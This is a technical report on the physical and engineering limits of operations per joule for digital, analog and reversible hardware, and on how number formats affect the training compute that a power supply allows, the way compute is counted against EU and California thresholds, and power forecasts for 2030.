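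Their largest model trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, which took roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ operations by their formula. NVIDIA's FP4 run for Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 3 million times as many operations, a recent frontier run of 10²⁶ operations took about 50 million times as many, and the reference run takes 500 million times as many.

A convincing simulation of analog training would train a model with several billion parameters on hundreds of billions of tokens. One digital FP4 run diverged only after 300 billion tokens, so a stable run of 2.5 billion tokens is weak evidence that a longer one would be stable. The simulation would also need several random seeds, realistic array sizes, cells that drift and wear out, and converters whose energy use is known.

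Settling the energy question would require a physical chip that trains a Transformer of perhaps 100 million parameters, with the backward pass and weight updates running on the chip. The useful measurement is the total energy it uses to reach a given loss, including converters, memory, digital gradient computation and writing the weights, compared with the energy a current digital chip uses to reach the same loss in FP8 or FP4.

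## Physical limits on operations per joule

Estimates of how much more efficient digital chips can become range from about tenfold to several millionfold. Most of the spread comes from differences in what each estimate counts, which may be one signal between transistors, a whole multiplication in a particular number format, or only the minimum heat that physics requires.

### The Landauer limit

Erasing information always releases some heat. A memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states cannot shrink, so the number available to the surroundings must at least double, which happens when they absorb heat. The minimum heat, called the Landauer limit, is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules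 and the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a maximum of 3.48 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. It cautions against comparing this number directly with a chip's FLOP per joule, because one FLOP changes many bits.

Reliable circuits need more energy than the Landauer limit because thermal motion can flip a bit. The chance that thermal motion carries an electron over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT). A barrier of 0.1 electronvolts fails about 2% of the time, while one of 1 electronvolt, or 56 times the Landauer limit, fails about twice in 10¹⁷ tries. Conventional circuits turn all of that energy into heat when they erase the bit because they discharge their capacitors abruptly, but physics does not require this.

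### A model of the best conventional chip

Ho and colleagues estimate how efficient CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all digital chips, could become. Their model describes a chip that works on 4-bit numbers at about room temperature:

energy per operation = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²

The first term is the energy per transistor switch times the number of switches. The second is the energy for charging wires, which depends on the supply voltage and on the wires' number, average length and capacitance per unit length. A wire loses ½CV² when it charges and another ½CV² when it discharges, so the second term has no factor of ½.

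| Quantity | Range | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q_S | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 10 times the Landauer limit | 350 times the Landauer limit |
| Switches per operation, N_T | 30 to 3,000 | Bare multiplier, 10% of transistors active | Tenfold overhead, most transistors active |
| Wire capacitance, C_L | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm | Tenfold improvement | Today's value |
| Wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | Transistors 2.5 nm wide | Industry forecast for 2037 |
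| Wires per operation, N | 30 to 3,000 | One per switch | One per switch |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Somewhat below the best value in circuit studies | Industry forecast |

The range for Q_S reflects Ho and colleagues' expectation that the need for reliability adds one to two orders of magnitude to the Landauer limit. They give the limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but the difference is small compared with the width of the range.

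The paper bases its estimate of the number of switches on a 4-bit integer multiplier made of 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. These use 6, 28 and 12 transistors each, for a total of 368, which the paper reduces to 300 because a circuit designed as a whole can share some parts. Typically only a tenth of the transistors switch in any clock cycle, which leaves 30. This count omits the addition in a MAC. By the same method, a 32-bit adder needs about 900 transistors, so a multiplier and adder together average about 600 for each of the MAC's two operations. Including the adder would double the low end to 60 switches.

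The industry roadmap projects no reduction in wire capacitance through 2037. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows signals. Better insulation between wires could reduce capacitance by at most a factor of four. Spacing the wires farther apart makes the chip larger, so signals must travel farther, and even light travels only 16 centimeters in one H100 clock cycle.

Ho and colleagues infer today's wire length from the H100's power. If all 700 watts went into charging wires and a tenth of the transistors switched in each cycle, every switch would charge about 240 nanometers of wire, five times the 48-nanometer spacing between gates on a recent manufacturing process. They assume this ratio stays the same as transistors shrink. The wire length would then be 190 nanometers at the roadmap's 38-nanometer spacing for 2037, and 12.5 nanometers for a transistor 2.5 nanometers wide.

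The voltage is hard to reduce because a transistor's "on" and "off" currents must differ clearly. Even an ideal transistor needs 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold. Switching is possible in theory at 36 millivolts, but the "on" current would then be only four times the "off" current. In studies of multiplier circuits, energy use is lowest at around 0.2 volts, because at lower voltages the circuits run so slowly that leakage uses more energy than the lower voltage saves. Other researchers argue that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts.

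The model ignores leakage power. The H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts at the leakage rates of older flat transistors, but only about 0.01 watts at the rates measured in FinFETs.

### Combining the ranges

At the logarithmic midpoint of every range, a 4-bit operation takes 300 switches. The transistors use 0.052 femtojoules (fJ) per operation, and the wires, each 49 nanometers long and operating at 0.245 volts, use 0.055 fJ. The total of 0.107 fJ corresponds to 9.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule.

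To allow for uncertainty, Ho and colleagues use a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the ranges and calculates the efficiency each time. The draws are uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 30 and 300 switches is as likely as one between 300 and 3,000. Capacitance, wire length and voltage may also depend on one another in unknown ways, so the simulation correlates them with random strength and direction, which widens the spread of results.

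The geometric mean efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, or 0.21 fJ per operation, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of five). The mean is half the midpoint value because the transistor and wire energies add, so a high sampled value for either lowers the efficiency, but a low value for only one hardly raises it. The number of switches contributes the most uncertainty because its range spans a factor of 100.

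The published range for wires alone is 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, but the parameters give 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The published upper figure is probably a misprint, because the paper elsewhere gives about 10¹⁹ as the most optimistic value for wires.

### What the model leaves out

The estimate does not apply to analog chips, in-memory computing, optical connections, carbon nanotubes or circuits that recover their charge. Progress in any of these could raise efficiency above the estimated limit without contradicting the model.

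The model's main omission is that it has no separate term for reading memory, which makes its estimate optimistic for conventional chips. The low end of its range for wire length describes wires inside an arithmetic circuit. An NVFP4 number takes 4.5 bits, so reading one from DRAM at today's 5 pJ per bit uses 22.5 pJ. If each operation used 0.21 fJ, a chip would have to perform more than 100,000 operations for each number it reads to keep memory from using more energy than arithmetic. The H100 needs about 590 operations per number to run at full speed in 16 bits. Even if the number only had to move across the chip, matching the energy of that movement at today's levels would take about 13,000 operations. A chip could approach the limit only if it reused data far more or moved it with far less energy.

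### Testing the 200-fold claim

Ho and colleagues estimate a 50% chance that efficiency will stop improving before it reaches about 200 times the H100's. Their limit is for 4-bit operations, but the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule is for 16-bit ones. They divide the limit by 16 to convert it to 16-bit operations, assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, as it does in a multiplier.

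The result depends heavily on this assumption. On NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell chips, rated efficiency changes in proportion to the number of bits, which would make the divisor 4. The estimate for integer MACs with 32-bit accumulators at 45 nanometers gives a divisor in between, at 6.

| Energy from 4 to 16 bits | 16-bit limit (10¹² FLOP per joule) | Gain over the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times (square of the bits) | 290 | 210 |
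| 6 times (integer MAC estimate) | 780 | 560 |
| 4 times (proportional to the bits) | 1,200 | 840 |

The square law fits the model's own logic, because both of its terms depend on how many transistors switch. However, the accumulator, data movement and control circuits grow more slowly with the number of bits, so 200-fold is probably too low a conversion of the 4-bit limit. Current chips make it possible to avoid the conversion altogether:

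| Chip | Rated FP4 efficiency (10¹² FLOP per joule) | Factor below the 4-bit limit |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (GB200) | 8.3 | 560 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 10.7 | 440 |
| Rubin | 15–19 | 240–310 |

The remaining gain for 4-bit arithmetic is therefore about 240- to 310-fold, or roughly 50- to 1,500-fold given the factor-of-five uncertainty. A gain of 240- to 310-fold would take 16 or 17 years at 40% a year, the trend for leading AI chips, but that trend includes past switches to shorter formats. At the 26% a year that GPUs achieved in FP32, it would take about 24 years.

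The number format also matters when forecasters use the limit. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule to cap the world's annual computing. This cap applies to 4-bit operations; a cap for 16-bit operations would be 4 to 16 times lower.

Some recent papers put the floor for digital chips much higher. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives about 100 fJ per operation and cites Ho and colleagues, among others, but Ho and colleagues estimate 0.2 fJ for 4 bits and 3.4 fJ for 16. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) labels the range from 1 to 100 fJ as beyond digital CMOS. Rubin's FP4 rating already implies 51 to 66 fJ per operation for the whole chip, which is below 100 fJ.

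### Why Frank sees only a tenfold gain

Michael Frank, who researched reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, believes conventional CMOS is much closer to its limit. In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) estimate that only about a tenfold gain remains for individual devices. The industry roadmap includes a further halving of logic signal energy, to about 0.2 fJ. They think perhaps another fourfold reduction is possible before thermal noise becomes a problem.

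In this estimate, the energy of a logic signal includes the energy to drive the wires and all the transistor inputs connected to a gate's output. These loads, together with oversized transistors and stray capacitance, raise the energy to 30 to 40 times that of the bare transistors.

The tenfold figure leaves out improvements in chip design. Frank and Edwards compare ASCI Red and Frontier, the world's top-ranked supercomputers in 1997 and 2022 respectively. Operations per joule rose about 42,000-fold between the two, which they divide into a 200-fold gain from devices and a 208-fold gain from everything else. If better design could again match the gain from devices, it would add another tenfold, for a total of around 100-fold, well within the uncertainty of Ho and colleagues' estimate.

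That does not fully reconcile the two estimates, because Ho and colleagues expect most of the gain to come from more efficient devices. The H100 uses about 0.048 fJ per switch, including wires, if a tenth of its transistors switch in each cycle. At the midpoint of the model's ranges, a switch and its wire use 0.00036 fJ, about 130 times less. The number of switches per 16-bit operation falls only threefold, from about 14,800 to 4,800.

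Voltage accounts for some of the disagreement. The midpoint of Ho and colleagues' range is 0.245 volts, which Frank and Edwards also examine. In Frank and Edwards' device model, this voltage reduces the energy of a signal sixfold compared with the end of the roadmap. Combined with the twofold gain on the roadmap, the reduction is twelvefold, far short of 130-fold. The rest comes mainly from Ho and colleagues' assumptions that transistors can shrink far beyond the roadmap and that wires can have less capacitance.

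Frank and Edwards put the practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic near the energy a brain uses each time a synapse fires, which they estimate at 28.6 fJ. Rubin's FP8 rating implies 103 to 131 fJ per operation, only about four times as much. Ho and colleagues' limit, converted to 8 bits by the square law, is 0.85 fJ. A future chip that used well under 28 fJ per FP8 operation would show that Frank and Edwards were too pessimistic.

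However, their starting figure of 253 fJ per FP8 operation for the H100 is somewhat off. The chip's power and rated speed imply 354 fJ for dense multiplication and 177 fJ in sparse mode.

### Cannell's argument about wires

Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency*, which argues that both brains and GPUs are near the practical limits for their kind of computing, reaches a conclusion similar to Frank's. Cannell estimated that GPUs in 2021 used a few hundred electrons per transistor switch, while a minimal transistor would use one, a gap of about two orders of magnitude. But each minimal transistor might also need ten minimal segments of wire, so the real gap would be closer to one order of magnitude.

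In this model, a wire is a chain of tiles, each about a nanometer long. Each tile passes a bit to the next and dissipates the energy needed to represent a bit reliably, between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt. The model gives about 100 fJ per bit per millimeter at 1 volt, and about 10 fJ at 0.1 volts. Cannell took the close match between these energies and those measured in real wires as evidence for the model.

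The pseudonymous critic DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that thermodynamics sets no such minimum. Moving a bit does not erase it, and a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a circuit can in principle recover all of that energy except kT ln 2. Cannell answered that the limits applied only to conventional computers, which lose all the energy of each bit, and agreed to state this more carefully.

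The reply is right about thermodynamics, but that does not show that conventional chips can improve much. A stronger objection to the tile model is that it does not describe how conventional wires work. A short wire on a chip charges as a whole and loses an energy of CV². At 2 picofarads per centimeter, the loss is 200 fJ per millimeter at 1 volt, which is within a factor of two of Cannell's figure. At 0.1 volts the loss is only 2 fJ per millimeter, a fifth of Cannell's figure for that voltage. The match at today's voltages therefore does not confirm the tile model, and lowering the voltage would save more energy than the model predicts.

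The wires in a processor could carry a readable signal at around a millivolt, but they run at hundreds of millivolts because the transistors at their ends need that much. Switches that worked at much lower voltages could cut wire energy by several orders of magnitude, but nobody yet makes them at the scale and reliability a processor requires.

### Forethought's millionfold estimate

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note, estimates the efficiency limit for hardware beyond conventional chips. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it loses 8 bits of information. Adding a little for intermediate steps, the note assumes 10 erased bits per operation. At 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. That is about 3 million times, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, above the note's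 figure of about 10¹³ for "today".

Assuming 10 erasures is more optimistic than it looks. In the simple layout described earlier, an 8-bit multiplier has 64 AND gates, with one output each, and 56 one-bit adders, with two outputs each. A conventional circuit overwrites all 176 outputs for the next multiplication. At one erased bit per output, the limit would be about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, 15 times lower. To erase only 10 bits, the circuit would have to undo most of its intermediate steps without losing their energy, which already requires largely reversible computing.

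Forethought also cites the 200-fold estimate for conventional chips, but its figure for "today", 10¹³ FLOP per joule, has no stated number format and differs from the baseline used in that estimate. The figure is seven times the H100's 16-bit efficiency and closest to Blackwell's FP4 rating. Multiplying it by 200 would give 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, which is seven times Ho and colleagues' 16-bit limit and less than half their 4-bit limit.

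The mismatch hardly affects Forethought's conclusions, because they are stated in orders of magnitude. In FP8, Blackwell is 6.9 orders of magnitude below 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, and Rubin is 6.5 to 6.6 below. Converting Ho and colleagues' limit to 8 bits puts it 120 to 310 times above Rubin's rating, which still rounds to two orders of magnitude. But the mismatch would matter in a forecast that depended on a factor of seven.

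### Thermal noise in analog arithmetic

The Landauer limit does not directly constrain analog arithmetic, since a current or voltage that varies smoothly need not erase any bits. Thermal noise constrains its precision instead. The noise on a capacitor has an average squared voltage of kT/C, so a signal of voltage V has a squared signal-to-noise ratio of CV²/kT. The energy CV² therefore equals kT times that ratio, which quadruples with each additional bit:

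minimum energy ≈ kT × 4ᵇ

for a result with b bits. The table compares this floor with the noise term in Murmann's formula for real converters, and with Ho and colleagues' digital limit scaled by the square law.

| Bits | Analog noise floor per result (fJ) | Noise term for real converters (fJ) | Digital limit per operation (fJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 66 | 0.85 |
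| 12 | 69 | 17,000 | 1.9 |

If each analog result represented a single multiplication, the thermal-noise floor would exceed the digital limit at about 9 bits. A crossbar has a lower floor per operation because each result sums a column of products. With 1,024 rows, the 12-bit floor is 0.07 fJ per MAC. Thermal noise therefore does not rule out precise analog arithmetic in large arrays, although the noise term for real converters is about 240 times the floor.

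Counting electrons gives a similar lower limit. If a signal consists of n electrons that arrive at random, their number varies by about √n, so distinguishing 256 levels takes about 65,000 (256²) electrons. Cannell's more detailed estimate for an 8-bit multiplication is about 100,000. Real arrays also have noise in their memory cells and amplifiers, as *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (2021) describes. For existing circuits, *A Review of SRAM-based Compute-in-Memory Circuits* (2024) finds that analog arithmetic is most efficient at 3 to 8 bits and digital arithmetic at 10 or more.

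A better converter cannot remove noise that is already in the array. Gonugondla, Sakr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications*, express this by adding up the noise from each source relative to the signal:

1/SNR_total = 1/SNR_analog + 1/SNR_inputs + 1/SNR_output

Here SNR is the squared signal-to-noise ratio, and the last two terms come from rounding the inputs and the output. Adding bits can make those two terms arbitrarily small, but the total SNR can never exceed that of the analog array. Each bit corresponds to about 6 decibels, and Gonugondla and colleagues consider 4 bits, or about 24 decibels, generally sufficient for running a trained network.

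Under Murmann's rule, taller arrays need more output bits. Gonugondla and colleagues avoid this by clipping the rare sums beyond four standard deviations. In their example with 7-bit inputs and weights, 8 output bits are then enough for any number of rows, while keeping every bit of the sum would take 16 to 20. *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) points out that using even one bit less can noticeably reduce an array's energy use.

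### A thermodynamic bound for whole networks

A network that computes slowly enough could in principle run without using any energy, according to *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025). The paper models each layer as a set of springs that pull its outputs toward the correct values. For any input, the springs have exactly one relaxed state, which is the network's answer. If the input changes slowly, the system moves from one relaxed state to the next and returns all the energy put into it. A digital bit, by contrast, has two long-lived states, and the Landauer limit applies when a circuit forces it into one of them.

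At a finite speed, the energy per inference is at least

d × kT × Γ × τ_L/τ

where d is the number of values in the widest layer, Γ is the squared signal-to-noise ratio, τ is the time allowed for the change and τ_L is a natural response time that grows with the square of the network's depth. At a fixed speed, going from 4 to 8 bits of precision multiplies Γ, and thus the minimum energy, by 256. Running 256 times more slowly would cancel the increase. Tkachenko estimates that at the fastest speed at which the network still settles on its answer, the bound is about kT for each value in the widest layer.

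The bound depends on how many values change, not on how many multiplications connect them, just as a crossbar needs only one reading per column. The table gives Tkachenko's order-of-magnitude estimates of energy per token in joules.

| Task | Current hardware | Landauer limit for 16-bit digital | Analog bound, full speed | Analog bound, very slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a 65-billion-parameter model | 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 |
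| Training a 671-billion-parameter model | 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻²² |

Training always uses some energy because it must leave the weights in a definite new state. The minimum is a few kT per parameter for the entire run, however many tokens are used. At one kT per parameter, the total for 671 billion parameters is about 3 billionths of a joule.

Tkachenko simulated a 1,510-parameter network that recognized handwritten digits. When the input changed slowly, the energy was within 4% of the theoretical minimum. Accuracy fell to chance when the energy dropped well below the thermal scale.

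These bounds are of little use for predicting what engineers can build, because they exclude the energy for converters, control circuits and storing the weights after training, which makes up most of the energy used in real analog hardware. The model also has no attention or normalization, so it does not describe a complete Transformer.

Estimates for specific devices have similar gaps. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) calculates that a machine driven by thermal fluctuations, which nobody has built, could classify a digit with about 10⁵ kT, less than a ten-millionth of the energy a digital chip would use. The digital figure assumes 1 pJ for each of 26,432 MACs, about four times Blackwell's rated energy in FP4. Using Blackwell's rating instead would reduce the advantage only about fourfold.

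### Reversible computing

Reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit by not erasing information. An AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could come from three pairs of inputs. A reversible circuit keeps enough data to reconstruct its inputs. It can compute a result, copy it to fresh memory, and run backward to return the intermediate values to their starting state without erasing information.

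The circuit must also recover its electrical energy, which engineers call adiabatic switching. Connecting a capacitor suddenly to a power supply loses ½CV² in the resistance of the path. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the loss is only about

(RC/t) × CV²

where R is the resistance. When t is 100 times RC, the loss is 1% of CV² instead of 50%, a 50-fold saving. The same method works for wires, so it avoids both terms in Ho and colleagues' model. Leakage sets a new limit, since slower switching gives each transistor more time to leak.

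Frank and Edwards estimate that at 0.245 volts, adiabatic switching would use about 0.0001 fJ per logic signal, compared with 0.04 fJ for conventional switching at the same voltage. The saving is 405-fold, or 2,400-fold when compared with conventional switching at the standard voltage at the end of the roadmap. These estimates are preliminary and exclude the extra circuits that reversible logic needs. The power supply is also a challenge because it must deliver a precisely shaped wave and recover most of the energy each cycle. Frank's group has simulated such a supply and, in 2020, sent a test chip with adiabatic logic for manufacturing.

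The largest savings also require very slow operation. Frank and Edwards calculate them for a die that draws only 0.01 watts. Even with a 405-fold advantage, that die would switch only as much as a conventional die drawing about 4 watts at the same voltage. A developer would need many more chips to finish a training run in the same time, so the electricity saved would have to be worth more than the extra hardware costs.

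In a summary published with *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Cannell also objects that reversible circuits let errors accumulate until they spend energy correcting them, whereas conventional circuits remove small errors at every step by erasing them. He adds that avoiding erasure takes extra space or time. Frank accepts that there are overheads, and says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) that the best designs will often be only partly reversible, with the balance shifting as devices improve. He estimates that reversible computing has received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing.

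## The largest training run a power supply allows

A power supply and a deadline limit the energy a training run can use. The size of the run then depends on how many operations the hardware performs per joule, and therefore on the number format. Forecasts for 2030 also assume a particular format, and assuming a different one can change the predicted power by a factor of three or more.

### Four ways to count compute

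A raw count ignores the width of the numbers, so two runs with the same count can use very different amounts of electricity.

A bit-weighted count multiplies each operation by the number of bits in its inputs. US export controls, in their October 2023 version, rate chips in a similar way. A chip's "total processing performance" is its rated speed for dense arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in the format, using whichever format gives the highest result. The H100 scores about 15,800 in both BF16 (989 × 16) and FP8 (1,979 × 8), more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. At its training speeds, Rubin scores 64,000 in BF16 but 140,000 in both FP8 and FP4, because NVIDIA sped up the shorter formats more.

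Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts chips to H100 equivalents by peak FLOP/s, so the count also depends on the number format. One Rubin chip equals 4 H100s in BF16 and almost 9 in FP8. The H100 has no FP4 circuits, but one Rubin chip in FP4 would equal about 18 H100s in FP8.

The last method counts effective operations, weighting each operation by how much it reduces a model's loss compared with a BF16 operation. The table applies all four methods to the reference run of 10²⁷ operations and also lists the energy the run's chips would use.

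| Measure | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw operations | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| Operations × bits | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| H100-equivalent years at rated peak | 32,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| Effective operations | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 9.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Blackwell chip energy at rated peak (GWh) | 133 | 67 | 33 |

The table assumes that FP8 operations are as effective as BF16 ones and that an FP4 run needs 10% more operations to match a BF16 run. For FP4, it counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s, the same ratio as in BF16 and FP8.

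Bit-weighted operations and H100-equivalent years track energy use closely, at least on chips whose speed doubles when the number of bits is halved. Raw operations are a much better guide to the model's capability. In this example, the FP4 run uses a quarter of the energy of the BF16 run but loses only 9% of the effective operations.

### What the legal thresholds count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities when its total training compute "measured in floating point operations is greater than 10^25", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission's 2025 guidelines refer to the Act's definition of a floating-point operation, which covers any mathematical operation involving floating-point numbers. Neither the article nor the definition specifies the width of the numbers.

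California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that the total includes fine-tuning and other modifications. The statute covers "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not avoid it by training in INT8. Read literally, the AI Act's definition leaves out purely integer arithmetic. Neither law specifies how to count a multiplication in an analog array.

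The reference run is therefore 100 times the EU threshold and 10 times the Californian one in any floating-point format. However, the format affects how large a run a developer can carry out with given chips. Suppose a developer's chips can perform 5 × 10²⁵ operations in BF16 in the time available, half the Californian threshold. At rated speeds, the same chips could perform 2 × 10²⁶ operations in FP4, twice the threshold, with the same electricity. About 1.8 × 10²⁶ of these would be effective, so the FP4 model would probably be considerably more capable, but a bit-weighted threshold would give both runs the same score.

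Regulators may also need to estimate a training run's total compute when the developer has not disclosed it. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes one method based on hardware and another based on the model's parameters. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, utilization and running time. However, a Blackwell chip's rated speed can differ by a factor of four depending on the number format, which an observer may not know. The parameter method estimates the total as 6 × parameters × training tokens, which doesn't depend on the format but requires knowing both quantities.

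A recital of the EU AI Act also counts computation used to improve a model before its release, including the generation of synthetic training data. A developer may use a different number format for that work than for the main training run. The raw operations are still easy to add up, but the total is a poor measure of energy use because energy per operation depends on the format.

Both thresholds could change. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold as technology develops. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53, the state's Department of Technology may advise the legislature on redefining which developers the law covers.

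### The power-limited bound

Rearranging the identity between operations and facility energy gives the largest run that a site can complete:

operations = power × time × rated operations per joule × utilization ÷ facility overhead

A 5 GW site running for 150 days uses 6.5 × 10¹⁶ joules, or 18 TWh. With a facility overhead of 2.5, the chips receive 7.2 TWh. At 40% utilization, the useful operations equal the number the chips could perform at their rated peak with 2.9 TWh, or 1.04 × 10¹⁶ joules. Multiplying that by the rated operations per joule gives the bound for each kind of arithmetic:

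| Arithmetic | Rated efficiency (10¹² operations per joule) | Raw operations | Effective operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, FP16 or BF16 | 2.1 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Blackwell, FP8 | 4.2 | 4.3 × 10²⁸ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ |
| Blackwell, FP4 | 8.3 | 8.6 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Analog passes at the threefold ceiling, FP8 weight gradients | 12.5 | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 7.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Analog passes at the threefold ceiling, FP4 weight gradients | 25 | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |
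| Estimated CMOS limit, 4-bit | 4,700 | 4.9 × 10³¹ | 4.4 × 10³¹ |

These results rest on several assumptions:

- Utilization, facility overhead and the share of rated power that chips draw are the same in every row.
- An FP4 run needs 10% more operations than BF16, and an analog run needs 1.8 times as many as a digital one. The second figure comes from simulations of models with about 30 million parameters.
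- The analog passes use no energy at all, and the energy for servers, networking and cooling falls in proportion to the energy for arithmetic.
- The whole site works on one training run for 150 days.

Analog hardware looks much less impressive in effective operations. With FP8 weight gradients, it allows more raw operations than all-digital FP4 but slightly fewer effective ones. If it used as much energy per operation as today's best measured analog chip, the energy saving relative to FP8 would be 2.1-fold instead of threefold, and the run would reach about 5 × 10²⁸ effective operations, hardly more than an ordinary FP8 run.

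The assumption of equal utilization favors shorter formats. In NVIDIA's tests on its B200 chip, training was only 1.32 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and 1.59 times as fast in FP4. If the chips drew the same power in each format, the 5 GW site could perform 2.9 × 10²⁸ operations in FP8 or 3.4 × 10²⁸ in FP4. About 3.1 × 10²⁸ of the FP4 operations would be effective. FP4's advantage over BF16 would shrink from 3.6-fold to 1.4-fold.

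Newer chips raise the bound by different amounts in different formats. At Rubin's ratings, the site could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in BF16, 0.8 to 1.0 × 10²⁹ in FP8, and 1.6 to 2.0 × 10²⁹ in FP4. If power were the only constraint, a developer who stayed with BF16 would gain almost nothing from replacing Blackwell with Rubin.

The CMOS row is far less certain than the others. Its estimate could be off by a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of 10³¹ to 2.4 × 10³² operations, and it leaves out most of the energy for reading memory. With 20 training tokens per parameter, a run at the central estimate would train a model with 640 trillion parameters on 13 quadrillion tokens, so a developer would have to find enough data as well as build the chips.

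The bound on training compute rises in direct proportion to the length of the run. However, *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, cites an estimate that no run should last longer than 14 to 15 months. Beyond that point, a developer who started later with better chips and algorithms would have a better model by the same date. Competition may shorten the practical limit further.

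### Two forecasts for 2030

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024, Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. The starting point was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a 16-bit format. Meta trained it for 72 days on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts, including the rest of the data center. The larger run would take 5,000 times as many operations, but three changes would keep its power demand from rising as much:

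- Hardware would become about four times as efficient, based on growth of 1.28 times a year.
- FP8 would double efficiency again.
- Runs would last about three times as long, or roughly 216 days.

Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200 times the power of the Llama run, or around 6 GW.

Epoch AI estimated that a 5 GW site could complete 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 if it ran for more than 300 days. The table's FP8 bound for 5 GW is lower, at 4.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because it assumes half that time and a chip with 1.5 times the H100's efficiency. With twice the time and four times the H100's efficiency, as Epoch AI assumed, the bound rises to 2.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

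Epoch AI's assumptions imply that a chip in 2030 would perform about 11 × 10¹² FP8 operations per joule at its rated peak. Blackwell Ultra already reaches 10.7 × 10¹² in FP4, and Rubin exceeds the 2030 figure. Developers could therefore reach the forecast's rated efficiency years early by switching from FP8 to FP4, although they would lose part of the gain to lower utilization.

EPRI's 2025 forecast starts from the growth of power demand, which was about 100 megawatts for the largest runs in early 2025. It assumes that training compute will keep growing 4.2-fold a year, hardware efficiency by 33–52%, and training time by 10–20%. Power demand then grows by

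compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × duration growth)

EPRI sampled all three rates at random from their ranges and found that the power needed for the largest runs would most likely grow 2.6-fold a year, with a range of 2.2 to 2.9, reaching 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030. Starting from Grok 3's compute, five years of the same 4.2-fold annual growth would lead to a run of about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so this forecast implies larger runs than the 2024 one.

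The lower efficiency rate, 33%, assumes the number format stays the same. The higher rate adds a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training that doubles efficiency over five years.

### Changing the format in the forecasts

The next table shows both forecasts recalculated for different formats. The target in the 2024 forecast remains 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The 2025 forecast starts from 100 megawatts in BF16 and covers five years. Each year, compute grows 4.2-fold, training time grows by 15%, and hardware efficiency within a fixed format improves by 26%. The columns for measured speed use NVIDIA's B200 results, and the FP4 rows include 10% more operations.

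| Format in 2030 | 2024 forecast, rated speed (GW) | 2024 forecast, measured speed (GW) | 2025 forecast, rated speed (GW) | 2025 forecast, measured speed (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 12 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| FP8 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 16 |
| FP4 | 3.3 | 8 | 5.6 | 14 |

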